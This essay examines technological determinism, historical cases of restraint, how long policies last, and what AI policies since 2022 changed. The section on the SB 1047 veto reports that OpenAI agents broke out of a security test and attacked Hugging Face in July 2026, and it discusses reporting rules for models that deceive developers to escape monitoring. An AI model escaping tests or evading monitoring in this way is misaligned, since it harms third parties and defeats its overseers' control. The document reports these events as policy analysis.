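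The historical record also leaves out the inventions that nobody made. Suppose that 1,000 inventions are possible, and that 2,000 inventors each pick one at random and succeed. The number of inventors per invention then roughly follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2. The chance that nobody picks a given invention is *e*⁻², or about 13.5%, so the inventors produce about 865 inventions and miss 135. Two or more people independently arrive at 594 of the 865, which is 69%. A historian who looked at this record would find Merton's pattern and might conclude that invention was inevitable, without knowing that anything was missing. (The historian of science Derek de Solla Price used a similar model, in which blindfolded people pick apples.)

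If another 2,000 inventors tried in each generation, they would eventually find nearly everything. The model therefore somewhat supports determinism about what people invent in the long run, but not about the order, which depends on what each generation decides to work on.

### Technologies that people knew and did not use

Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the things that different civilisations developed independently. Drago replies that Mesoamerican craftsmen put wheels on toys, but nobody there built carts. The Maya had paved causeways, one more than sixty miles long. Some historians blame a lack of draught animals. Drago answers that people could have pushed carts or barrows, and that the Incas had llamas. His point about barrows is stronger than his point about llamas, because the Incas lived thousands of kilometres away and, as far as archaeologists know, had no wheels.

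He also mentions Roman concrete, whose recipe was lost for nearly two thousand years, and a Greek machine for tracking the heavens that had no equal until at least the fourteenth century. A society can evidently fail to use a technique it knows, or forget it. But carts, concrete and clockwork all became common eventually, and a determinist can reply that they only claimed this would happen at some point.

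Drago thinks this reply makes determinism unfalsifiable, because the determinist can say that any neglected technology offered no decisive advantage and that any delay was too short to count. Barnett and colleagues are open to this criticism on human cloning. They accept that it looks like a genuine counterexample, but say that one human generation is too short a time to judge by.

Determinists could make their thesis testable by stating in advance which technologies offer large, quick advantages and how long a delay would count against the thesis. Barnett and colleagues come close to this when they treat nuclear weapons, rather than nuclear power, as the true test of whether humanity can control technology.

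### How competition forces adoption

A determinist also has to explain why people adopt technologies they could ignore. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025, the political scientist Allan Dafoe agreed with an old argument against determinism, that technology only gives people options, but added that military and economic competition forces people to take them. Many groups may ignore a new technology at first, but once one group gains an advantage from it, the others must adopt it too or lose resources to that group.

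This can happen only if the groups are rivals, the advantage outweighs the drawbacks, and the rivals cannot agree on limits. It also takes time, because a ministry or a company can ignore a useful technology for years before losing ground to a competitor. Determinism therefore fits the history of continents over centuries better than the history of one country over a decade.

Tokugawa Japan fits Dafoe's account well. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists Japan's 250-year ban on firearms among many cases in which people delayed or abandoned a technology, though in practice the shogunate restricted guns more than it banned them. The shogunate faced no serious foreign enemy for most of that time, and it began to rearm soon after American warships arrived in 1853.

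How long a country can refuse a technology depends on how fast its rivals pull ahead. If a rival that adopts the technology gains 2% a year on a country that does not, it is about 10% ahead after five years, which is probably tolerable. If the rival gains 30% a year, its economy is nearly four times as large as the country's after five years. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to bring rapid growth, which would put enormous pressure on a country that refused it altogether. A country that adopted AI but delayed each new model by a month for audits would face much less pressure. Even at 30% a year, it would be only about 2% behind, and the gap would not widen unless the delay grew.

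Rivals may also get better at agreeing on limits. Governments now have satellites, inspectors and permanent treaty organisations, and a civilisation that could reliably make and check agreements could choose which technologies to develop. This seems unlikely to happen in time for AI. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature 23 years after Hiroshima, and several forecasts put AGI much less than 23 years away.

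### Nuclear weapons

Nobody prevented nuclear weapons from being built, but their timing depended a good deal on people's choices. The United States rushed to build the bomb largely because it feared that Germany would have one first, although the German army had given up on a usable bomb by 1942. Without that fear, and a war to justify the expense, the first bomb might have come years later.

Restraint has greatly limited the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 or 20 countries might have them by 1975, but only nine have them today. Maas estimates that governments undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and they abandoned most of them.

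This is surprising if restraint always fails when the military advantage is large. A determinist might answer that many of the countries that stopped, such as South Korea, had American protection as a substitute for a bomb. Barnett and colleagues do say that restraint is easy when people have a substitute, but governments created this one by signing alliances. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 then gave each country some assurance that its neighbours would hold back too. Policy can therefore change the conditions that determinists say decide whether restraint works. It was not the only reason countries stopped, since a bomb is difficult and expensive to build and some of the programmes would have failed anyway.

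Governments have also limited nuclear weapons. No country has exploded one in war since 1945, and the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but nobody built it.

### Human cloning

Restraint may have helped keep human cloning from being developed at all. Scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep from an adult cell, and two decades later researchers in China cloned monkeys by a similar method, using fetal cells. Nobody has produced a verified human clone, and dozens of countries have banned attempts to do so.

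Bans are only part of the reason people haven't cloned humans. Cloning an animal usually takes many failed attempts, so trying it on people would mean miscarriages and sick children, and very few people want a clone badly enough to accept that. Barnett and colleagues are also right that cloning would take decades to give any country an advantage. Cloning shows that people can leave a possible technology alone when they lose little by doing so. That is weak evidence that they would leave AI alone, because companies can sell AI as soon as it works.

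### Encryption

The American controls on encryption in the 1990s fit Barnett and colleagues' argument much better. The government restricted exports of strong encryption by treating it as a munition, and in 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would have let officials with legal authority decode private calls. Barnett and colleagues say these efforts collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet. That is true of the Clipper chip, but the government did not lift most of the export controls until 2000. They also say the government prosecuted developers, but in the best-known case, it investigated Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, for about three years and then dropped the matter without charging him.

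The controls did not stop strong encryption from existing and slowed its spread by a few years at most, but they changed how people used it. To comply, American companies gave foreign customers versions with deliberately short keys, and in 1995 a French researcher broke one of those keys in eight days. Many programs kept the weak setting for years after the law changed. In 2015, 15 years after the policy's repeal, researchers showed that attackers could trick browsers and websites into using that setting, so the policy was still making people less safe.

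Encryption software is harder to control than nuclear weapons because anyone can copy it at almost no cost, whereas a country that wants a nuclear bomb has to obtain uranium or plutonium. Training a frontier AI model also requires something hard to obtain, a huge data centre, which is difficult to hide. But once the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), people can copy it as easily as they copied the encryption program PGP. A government therefore has a much better chance of restricting a model before its weights are published.

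### How often people hold back

These cases are famous, so they are weak evidence of how common restraint is. Maas has listed about 160 candidate cases, though he says many need much more analysis. Several had nothing to do with safety. English investors ignored mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Soviet officials cancelled an early version of the internet. Researchers may have neglected neural networks, the basis of today's AI, for decades because funding and hardware favoured a different approach.

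Maas suspects that restraint in developing technology is more common than it looks. Historians remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties but write little about technologies that nobody built. They may also assume that a government dropped a project because it was unworkable.

But it is just as easy to overestimate how much people can steer technology. Maas attributes the decline of the early electric car partly to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but the batteries of the time also held far less energy than a tank of petrol. His list shows that restraint happens, but not how likely it is, because nobody has counted the technologies that people tried and failed to hold back.

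Maas himself expects restraint to be harder with AI. People have found it easier to abandon a technology when it took years to yield a product, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. AI developers can sell each model while they work on the next, and many companies in several countries are building them.

Belief in technological determinism can also help make it true. *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026) begins with a remark by Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that when influential people believe that technology drives history, their belief has real consequences, even if it is wrong. The American fear of a German atomic bomb is a good example. If every AI company expects its rivals to build a dangerous system whatever it does, each has a reason to build it first, and afterwards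 the outcome will look inevitable.

### A fixed list in an open order

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, states a careful version of the determinist view about what people will eventually invent. His technological completion conjecture holds that, as long as scientific and technological work does not effectively cease, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that any possible technology could give them.

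Bostrom argues that general progress makes neglected inventions easier to develop, until even a tiny effort is enough or somebody reaches the same capability by another route. The conjecture would be false if some possible technology were too difficult to develop even with unlimited effort, or if people never developed one that they could have. It also does not apply if research stops, as it would if a catastrophe ended civilisation.

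This claim is much weaker than the one Barnett and colleagues make. It concerns capabilities, which people can often get from different technologies, as they get electricity from coal, uranium or sunlight. It also sets no date. Bostrom says the results may still depend on the order in which technologies arrive, the laws and customs around them, people's choices and chance. People might gain a capability and never use it.

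Barnett and colleagues claim that technologies are invented in a fixed order. Their evidence is that some inventions require others, as a telescope requires ground lenses. But this leaves the order open when neither of two inventions requires the other. Drago gives the example of computer security, where he sees no reason in principle why tools for attack must come before tools for defence.

Differential technological development, which Bostrom helped to introduce as a strategy, depends on people being able to influence the course of technology. Drago's main precedent is renewable energy, including solar panels, which governments subsidised until they could compete.

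A simple model shows how much the order can matter. Suppose that a dangerous technology and a protection against it arrive independently, at constant average rates of *d* and *p* per year. While the danger exists without the protection, an irreversible catastrophe happens at a rate of *h* per year. The probability of catastrophe is then

$$P = \frac{d}{d+p} \times \frac{h}{h+p}$$

The first fraction is the probability that the danger arrives before the protection, and the second is the probability that catastrophe then happens before the protection arrives. With *d* and *p* at 0.1 and *h* at 0.05, the probability of catastrophe is 1/2 × 1/3, or about 17%. If a government doubles *p* by paying for more research on the protection, that probability falls to 1/3 × 1/5, or about 7%. If it instead halves *d* by slowing work on the dangerous technology, the probability falls to 1/3 × 1/3, or about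 11%.

Unless a catastrophe comes first, both technologies arrive under every one of these policies, so the list of inventions is the same, as a determinist would expect. But the better policy lowers the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, and this benefit is permanent because the catastrophe it prevents would be permanent. If people could recover fully from the harm, developing the technologies in a better order would only spare them some suffering before they recovered.

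The model assumes that researchers can work on the protection before the danger exists, which is often untrue. Researchers may be unable to test a method of supervising very capable AI until such AI exists. The first fraction is then 1, because the danger always comes first. Doubling *p* still cuts the probability from 33% to 20%, but slowing the dangerous technology achieves nothing, because nobody can use the extra time. People who favour delaying AI therefore need to say what researchers would do with the delay.

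### When timing and ownership last

Changing only when a technology arrives often has little effect on the long-run outcome. If AGI arrived in 2037 instead of 2035 and everything else stayed the same, people in 2200 would hardly notice. But the delay would certainly matter to people alive in the 2030s, and this is the serious part of Barnett and colleagues' case against delay. About 60 million people die each year. If automated research could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 6 million more deaths.

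But suppose a delay lowered the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. With about 8 billion people alive, that would save 80 million lives in expectation, about as many as would be lost to 13 years of delay, even without counting future generations. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much a delay would reduce the risk, which Barnett and colleagues do not estimate.

A difference in timing can also have lasting effects if it decides who has a technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China qualified because it had done so in October 1964, but India did not explode one until 1974. Diplomats might have chosen a later date if China had been slower, but the date they chose still excludes India more than fifty years after its test.

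*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Barnett and colleagues by a self-described technodeterminist, uses the British Empire as a larger example. It argues that Britain was bound to lose its empire, but that how each country left still matters. Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully. India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands, and India still has border disputes with two nuclear-armed neighbours. These countries already differed a great deal under British rule, so how they left cannot explain every difference between them now, but it plausibly explains some.

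The essayist also thinks determinism makes full automation more worrying. If the way a society produces things shapes how its rulers behave, a government that no longer needs its citizens' labour may treat them badly, as many oil-rich governments do. It would then matter a great deal who controls the AI systems and whether voters can remove those people from power. Drago argues that companies have the best reason to build AI that helps workers while ordinary people still have wages to spend on it. If too many people lose their jobs first, that market may disappear. He admits that nobody knows whether such AI could compete with full automation for long. But if he and the essayist are right about bargaining power, citizens have more influence over the ownership of AI before automation than they will afterwards.

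Rules about how AI is used are usually easier to change than who owns it. A legislature can rewrite an audit requirement every year, but it would struggle to take AI systems away from an owner it had come to depend on. A rule about use is therefore most likely to affect the final outcome if it is in force when someone is about to gain control that would be hard to take back.

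## How long do policies last once they are made?

How likely a rule is to be in force at a decisive moment depends on how long policies usually last. Some don't last a year. Missouri voters approved paid sick leave in November 2024, and by the following July the state had repealed it, as Kutner reported in *Mo. Paid Leave Rollback Shows Wage Ballot Measure Limits* (2025). Others last for generations. In 2023 the economist Zach Freitas-Groff pointed out that Oregon had an income tax and neighbouring Washington did not, seemingly because of choices nearly a century old. (Washington's voters approved one in 1932, but the state's highest court struck it down the next year.)

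Anyone can find examples like these to support either view. Freitas-Groff's own research is more useful, because it measures what usually happens.

### Close votes

Simply comparing policies that passed with policies that failed would overstate how much the vote affects whether a policy is in place later. Popular policies are more likely to pass, but they are also more likely to survive, or to pass on a second attempt if they fail at first.

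Freitas-Groff therefore studied state referendums whose vote share was within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, usually 50%. A measure that gets 50.3% of the vote is hardly more popular than one that gets 49.7%, and bad weather on polling day could have reversed either result. If measures that barely passed are much more often in force decades later than measures that barely failed, the vote itself is probably the reason. This method, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, estimates how far the outcome jumps at the threshold after allowing for any gradual trend on either side.

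Zach Freitas-Groff's dissertation covers more than 800 policies that American states have put to close referendums since 1900. After 100 years, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force. Just under 40% of those that narrowly failed were also in force, because the state had later adopted them or some version of them. Stanford IRiSS's summary of the dissertation, *Zach Freitas-Groff*, reports a difference of 40 percentage points after 20, 40 and 100 years.

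The 80% figure measures survival. The counterfactual effect is the gap of about 40 points, half as large. Most studies of how long policies last report only survival, which can make a policy look far more consequential than it was.

The gap starts at 100 points because one policy has just passed and the other hasn't. It narrows mainly in the first few years or decades, as states adopt policies they had rejected, and then levels off. Freitas-Groff estimates its half-life at about 50 years. If it kept halving at that rate, it would be 25 points after a century, so the differences that survive the early decades evidently fade more slowly.

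He infers that passing a policy adds at least 100 years, on average, to the time it is in force. Much of that is extrapolation. If the gap falls steadily from 100 points to 50 in the first 50 years, and to 40 in the next 50, passing the policy adds about 60 years during the first century. The other 40 have to come from later years, which nobody has observed. The estimate of the gap after 100 years also depends on referendums that states held before the mid-1920s. He has since said that he could see using 50 to 100 years, to allow for policies that stop mattering while they are still in force. Even 50 years is ten times the five years or so that charities often assume when they estimate what a political campaign achieves.

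The result looks much the same for policies on different topics, from the left and the right, and with large and small effects on state budgets. The effect grew when he left out policies that had arguably become obsolete, because states often repeal such policies. The result therefore isn't due to obsolete laws that nobody bothered to remove.

### Why the losers rarely come back

Freitas-Groff attributes persistence to falling public attention. Interest in an issue rises and falls, and campaigners are most likely to get a measure onto the ballot when interest is unusually high, so it will probably be lower in later years. The losing side then struggles to find volunteers and donors, whether for another attempt to pass the measure or for a repeal, so the outcome of the vote stands even if voters have since changed their minds.

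He found no evidence that people come to like a policy after living with it, or that policies build their own support over time. This counts against relying on policy feedback to protect a law. Social Security did build its own support, but it pays tens of millions of people every month, and few policies decided by referendum do anything similar. Audit firms may well defend an AI audit rule, but inattention seems to do more than organised defenders to keep typical state policies in place.

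If this explanation is right, policies that attract little interest should be more likely to persist, and they are. Policies were less likely to persist if they had received more news coverage before the election season, or if they directly affected more people. More people watch these issues, so someone is more likely to reopen them. The difference is modest, though, and some policies that attract more attention also last.

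### Policies that come back weaker

Freitas-Groff also looked at legislation in Congress and the states, and at referendums in other countries. These samples are smaller and cover fewer years, but the pattern is similar. One difference that matters for AI is that failed bills in Congress often passed later in a weaker form, and he found something similar with taxes. A legislature can easily lower a tax rate or narrow a law's coverage to win a few more votes, but it is harder to find a halfway version of, say, a lottery.

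Most AI rules are negotiable. Suppose that a legislature votes down a strict audit rule, and five years later passes a milder one that prevents 60% as much harm. The first vote then loses all of the strict rule's benefit for five years and 40% of it after that. A researcher who checked only whether the state had an audit rule would find that the first vote had no effect from the sixth year on.

Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, used the same method on referendums about preserving land, where campaigners can also resize a failed measure and try again. Per 100 places, those that narrowly rejected a measure later held about 50 more referendums than those that narrowly approved one, and passed about 28 more. If the later measures were as large as the original ones, roughly 72% of the initial difference between the two groups remained.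 That is a substantial lasting effect, though many of the defeats only delayed a measure's passage.

Researchers can study elections in the same way. LSE's *Elections have big consequences that last for decades* reports that American legislators who barely win a seat often go on to long careers, and keep voting much as they did at first even when their district is more moderate. A few hundred ballots can therefore change how a district's representative votes for decades. This too is a counterfactual effect, but only on one member's votes, and one vote seldom decides whether a bill becomes law.

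### Agencies, programmes and constitutions

Most other research on durability measures only survival, and its results depend heavily on what counts as a death. In 1976 the political scientist Herbert Kaufman found that just 15% of the federal agencies that existed in 1923 had disappeared by 1973. David Lewis's *Confronting the Myth of Agency Immortality* (2002) objects that Kaufman left out every agency that was created after 1923 and closed before 1973, so his sample favoured the durable ones. Lewis counted agencies founded since 1946 instead. By 1997, 251 of the 426 had ceased to exist, or 59%, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. (The paper's own summary gives 62%.)

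Lewis's method probably errs in the other direction, because he counted an agency as dead if its name and functions had both changed. Libgober (2020) asks whether an agency has ceased to exist if its former staff carry on the same functions in a new legal body. For example, the United States abolished its Immigration and Naturalization Service in 2003, but three new agencies took over its work. A formal count would include this as a death, even though the change might have made little difference to a migrant at the border.

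Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, found that federal programmes are also often terminated or restructured. They examined all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003 (UChicago News, *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*). They argue that a Congress is most likely to cut or end a programme when its partisan make-up differs greatly from that of the Congress that created the programme. Terminations jumped in Ronald Reagan's first year as president, when Republicans had just taken the Senate, and again after Republican gains in the 1990s. When the parties that had held the majority lost an average of 10% of their seats, spending on programmes fell by around 4%.

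Between 1989 and 2012, British ministers tended to close executive agencies that earlier ministers had set up, especially those that attracted a lot of media attention. Missing performance targets did not make an agency more likely to close. A new minister who wanted recognition could therefore close an AI agency even if it did its job well.

Even national constitutions typically last only about 19 years, according to Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, who studied those written since 1789. But drafters often copy much of the old text into the new constitution, so individual rules can last much longer than the document.

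These numbers don't measure the effect of the original decision, because they don't show what would have existed without it. They also leave out effects that continue after a programme ends. For example, a programme that closes after six years may have trained the people who run the field for the next thirty.

### A text in force and an effect that lasts

Haselswerdt (2014), in *The Lifespan of a Tax Break*, notes that later politicians may repeal a programme, underfund it, amend it, or expand it far beyond what its creators planned. A law can also weaken without anyone acting. The American federal minimum wage has been $7.25 an hour since 2009, and by 2024 inflation had cut what it buys by nearly a third.

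Amendments make it even harder to interpret how long a law survives. Congress passed the modern Clean Air Act in 1970 and rewrote large parts of it in 1977 and 1990. The original law lasted seven years if a major amendment counts as its end, but it is still in force if only repeal counts. Neither definition measures how much cleaner the air is because Congress acted in 1970.

A policy's effects can also outlast the policy itself, as happened with the American controls on encryption. For decades after Prohibition ended in 1933, Americans drank less per person than they had before it began, though the Depression was part of the reason.

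With AI, the greater danger is that a law will stay in force after it has stopped being useful. SB 53, California's law on frontier models, sets a compute threshold, so its duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If engineers halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, then by 2036 they could match a model at today's threshold with about 10²³ operations, a thousandth as much. The law might remain unchanged until then and still not cover the smaller developers who could by that time build something dangerous. State officials must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year from 2027, but the updates take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

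Freitas-Groff suspects that policies last so long that technological change may do more than politics to end their usefulness. If so, the half-life of a referendum is a poor guide to how long an AI rule will stay useful, because the rule will probably stop working long before anyone repeals it.

### What attention does to AI rules

Unlike the typical subject of a referendum, AI is also attracting more attention every month, and it already influenced many votes in November. If most policies last because people pay little attention to them, AI policies should not last as long.

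Attention makes people more likely to repeal a rule that passed and more likely to revive one that failed, so it narrows the gap between states that passed a rule and states that rejected it. Which of these happens depends on what the public wants. If voters want stricter AI rules, the gap will narrow mostly because states that first rejected the rules adopt them later. Those states will be safer as a result, but the early vote will have made less difference.

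Freitas-Groff later added a simulation to his paper that roughly estimates this effect. After a century, persistence was about 25% smaller for policies with more than 55% support than for close votes, because popular measures are more likely to pass eventually. The corresponding gap would be about 30 points instead of 40.

Opponents can fail to repeal a policy even when it draws attention. Mayhew and Yan's *Intensity, Geography, and Time* (2025) examines three American controversies that led to memorable drives for repeal. One drive ended Prohibition within 14 years. Another targeted a section of the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 that lets states forbid contracts requiring workers to join a union. In 1965 the House voted to repeal that section, but the Senate blocked the bill, and the section is still law.

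The public is also unlikely to follow every part of an AI law equally closely. Voters may argue for years about whether AI companies should face audits, but few will ever have an opinion on who assigns the auditor or how a statute defines a critical incident. If Freitas-Groff is right that policies last longer when they get little attention, these details are likely to stay as the first legislature wrote them. They therefore deserve particular care, since a mistake in an obscure clause could last longer than one in the main rule.

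Freitas-Groff also estimates that successfully proposing a policy has about a 50% larger effect than getting an existing proposal passed, because a policy that nobody proposes has no campaigners waiting to try again. The incoming governor already supports California's audit mandate, so the smaller estimate applies there. The larger one might apply to an AI issue that has no organised supporters yet.

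### The first ten years

The political scientist Eric Patashnik told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that government programmes are most vulnerable in their first decade. Citing the research by Berry and colleagues, he put the chance that a young programme will change form or end at 4% to 5% a year. At that rate, about 60% to 66% of programmes last ten years intact (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60 and 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66).

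An agency's risk of being closed may peak some time after its creation. Carpenter and Lewis's *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004) argues that politicians close an agency only after they have learned how it performs. The risk should then rise before it falls, and data on federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 show that it doesn't simply decline with age. A new AI agency might face little risk in its first year or two, then the most risk just as frontier models become much more capable.

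For AI, these early years may matter more than the rest of the century. In the earlier worked example, the long-run part of a rule's value was the gap in the probability that the rule is in force, times *q* (the chance that it then matters) and the stakes *S*. Write *g*(*t*) for the gap *t* years after the vote. If the decisive moment comes in ten years, the long-run part is

$$g(10) \cdot q \cdot S$$

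This expression does not include the gap after 100 years. For example, suppose Rule A opens a gap of 60 points after ten years but has no effect after 20, while Rule B opens a gap of 40 points that lasts for a century. With *q* at 10% and *S* at 100, as before, A is worth 6 units at the decisive moment and B is worth 4, even though anyone who ranked policies by persistence would strongly prefer B.

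The moment may not come in ten years. Suppose there is a probability *x* that it comes in 50 years instead. Rule A is then worth 6(1 − *x*), while B is worth 4 at either date, so the two are equal when *x* is one third. Someone who gives the later date less than a one-in-three chance should choose A, which is more likely to survive the first decade. Someone who gives it a higher chance, because they expect AI to develop more slowly, should choose B, which lasts longer. The more slowly AI develops, the more of the century that Freitas-Groff considers is relevant.

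The historical record can also replace some of the invented numbers in that example, where the gap was 30 points. Among close referendums, the gap is still about 40 points after 20 years, so it should be at least that large after ten years for an ordinary state policy. Public attention, broad support for regulation, and the ease of passing a milder rule later all suggest a smaller gap for AI. Thirty points is therefore a reasonable estimate for a rule with no obvious successor, but it is a guess by analogy. Nobody has measured the gap for AI laws, since the oldest are only a few years old.

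A rule can stay on the books after it stops working. If 63% of rules survive for ten years but a third of the survivors have no money or staff, or no longer cover the systems that matter, only 42% of the original rules still work when they are needed most. A legislature could raise that figure by funding rules several years in advance or by letting an agency update a compute threshold itself. Small gains in early survival also add up. Cutting a rule's yearly risk of ending from 5% to 2% raises its chance of lasting ten years from 60% to 82%.

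## What have AI policies since 2022 changed?

AI laws are too recent to study the way Freitas-Groff studied referendums. But enough has happened since October 2022 to ask what a government or company decided, how much of that decision is still in force, what developers or states did differently, and whether they would have done it anyway. This section asks those questions about President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, American chip export controls, the European Union's AI Act, and AI companies' voluntary promises.

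### A number that outlived its order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required companies to tell the government about very large training runs, so its drafters had to define "very large". The order's passage on foreign customers who rent American computers covers any model that needs "a quantity of computing power greater than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations" (Federal Register, 2023), and the reporting requirement for American developers used the same figure.

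Probably no existing model was that large. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to require regular reporting, but it had not finished the rule when Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued. Few training runs, if any, had crossed the threshold by then.

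The number survived because California copied it. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, repeats the order's phrase and adds that the training must have cost more than $100 million. The bill also defines a computing cluster, and here the copying is unmistakable. The order describes machines "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s" that can perform 10²⁰ operations per second. SB 1047 has the same odd phrase and the same two numbers. (Such a cluster would need 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform 10²⁶ operations without a pause.)

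Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. The text of SB 53 in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations but replaces its cost test with a revenue test, so the heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act originally used SB 1047's combination of computing power and cost, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Lawmakers then replaced much of the text with California's, and the definition of a frontier model in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is now identical to SB 53's.

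California almost certainly took its exact compute threshold, 10²⁶ operations, from the order, but it might have set one anyway. Inside Global Tech reported that the experts Newsom convened after the veto thought training compute might be the "most attractive option" for deciding which models to cover. The European Union chose a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. If California had done the same, its law would have started to apply to the largest models about 18 months earlier, because the computing power used to train them has grown roughly 4.5-fold a year (ln 10 / ln 4.5 ≈ 1.5 years).

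By 2026 this made little difference to the biggest developers, because their newest models would probably exceed either threshold. The 10²⁶ threshold may therefore have had the least effect of any part of Biden's order, even though it has lasted the longest.

### What the veto delayed

SB 1047 would have done much more than SB 53. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to be able to shut it down completely. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm, and required them to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2026. A state agency would also have updated the compute threshold by regulation, without a legislative vote on each change.

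None of this is in SB 53, which an analyst for the California Legislature called "much narrower than its predecessor". SB 1047 came back in this weaker form within a year, much as failed bills in Congress often do. Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047, now wants independent verification. Since no mandate can begin before 2027, his veto delayed compulsory audits in California by at least a year. His new plan may be stronger than the bill he vetoed. SB 1047's auditors would mainly have checked whether a company had complied with its own safety protocol and the bill's general standards, whereas under the new plan the state would set baseline standards.

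The veto also changed which accidents developers must report. SB 1047 would have covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. Under SB 53, developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

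The difference between SB 53's definition and SB 1047's became important in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and found that about 700 agents had taken part. No injuries were reported, so whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the attack depends on how one reads its clause about deception. SB 1047's definition would have covered the attack more easily.

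New York also weakened its RAISE Act. The amendment cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. MultiState notes that the final version also omits audits and whistleblower protections. But New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and created an office, funded by large developers, to administer the law. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) point out that this gives the country another distinct state standard while Trump is trying to replace state rules with a federal law. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so there is no record of its effects yet.

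It is hard to tell how much either law has changed what developers do. Legislators in both states acknowledged that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. SB 53 adds a requirement that a large developer "write, implement, comply with" its framework, and the state can fine it for breaking its own rules. The developer may still change its framework, even to remove a safeguard, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

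### What became of the institute

The Biden administration founded the AI Safety Institute inside the Commerce Department in November 2023 to carry out testing and write guidance under Biden's executive order on AI. The institute survived the order's repeal. Trump's officials renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and in 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. David Lewis, who counted a federal agency as terminated only when both its name and its functions had changed, might still count this one as surviving, since its staff still test frontier models.

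But the US centre for AI safety has no permanent head and a budget of $10 million, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. One director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said that the administration had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Some hope the arrangement will bring the centre influence and money, while critics fear that officials will soften its findings to suit the industry.

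The centre can still produce useful work. On 16 October, it and two security agencies published ten practices for handling agents that act without instruction. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that these cover any significant uninstructed action that compromises an operator's controls, whether or not anyone is hurt. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would count. The federal definition is thus broader than California's, but the practices are voluntary. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* says that the document draws on the centre's experience of testing frontier models, which it could hardly have gained if Trump had closed it in January 2025.

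In June 2026 Trump brought back another part of Biden's approach with an order asking developers to let the government examine powerful new models for 30 days before wider release. An earlier outline had asked for 90 days, and the final version forbids agencies to require a licence or advance approval (Defense One, 2026). Officials will decide which models the order covers by testing the models' ability to attack computer systems, without a fixed compute threshold.

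The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the tasks in Trump's order resemble those in Biden's. The two administrations disagreed about much else and may have reached the same answer to the same problem independently, in which case Biden's order made little difference to Trump's. Trump gave the classified testing mainly to the National Security Agency and other security bodies, while CAISI's parent agency has only a smaller role elsewhere in the order. His officials were also reacting to models that had become good at hacking.

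### Chips for China

In October 2022 the Commerce Department barred sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. This policy is easier to assess than most because people can count chips. But the government kept changing the controls and Nvidia kept adapting, which makes it harder to tell how the controls worked.

Nvidia first designed slower chips that fell just inside the limits. *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race*, a 2023 essay by Schneider and Mittelsteadt, put Chinese companies' orders that year at $5 billion. The government banned those chips in October 2023, but the Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 of them to train the model that brought it worldwide success in early 2025. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and that money had never been an obstacle.

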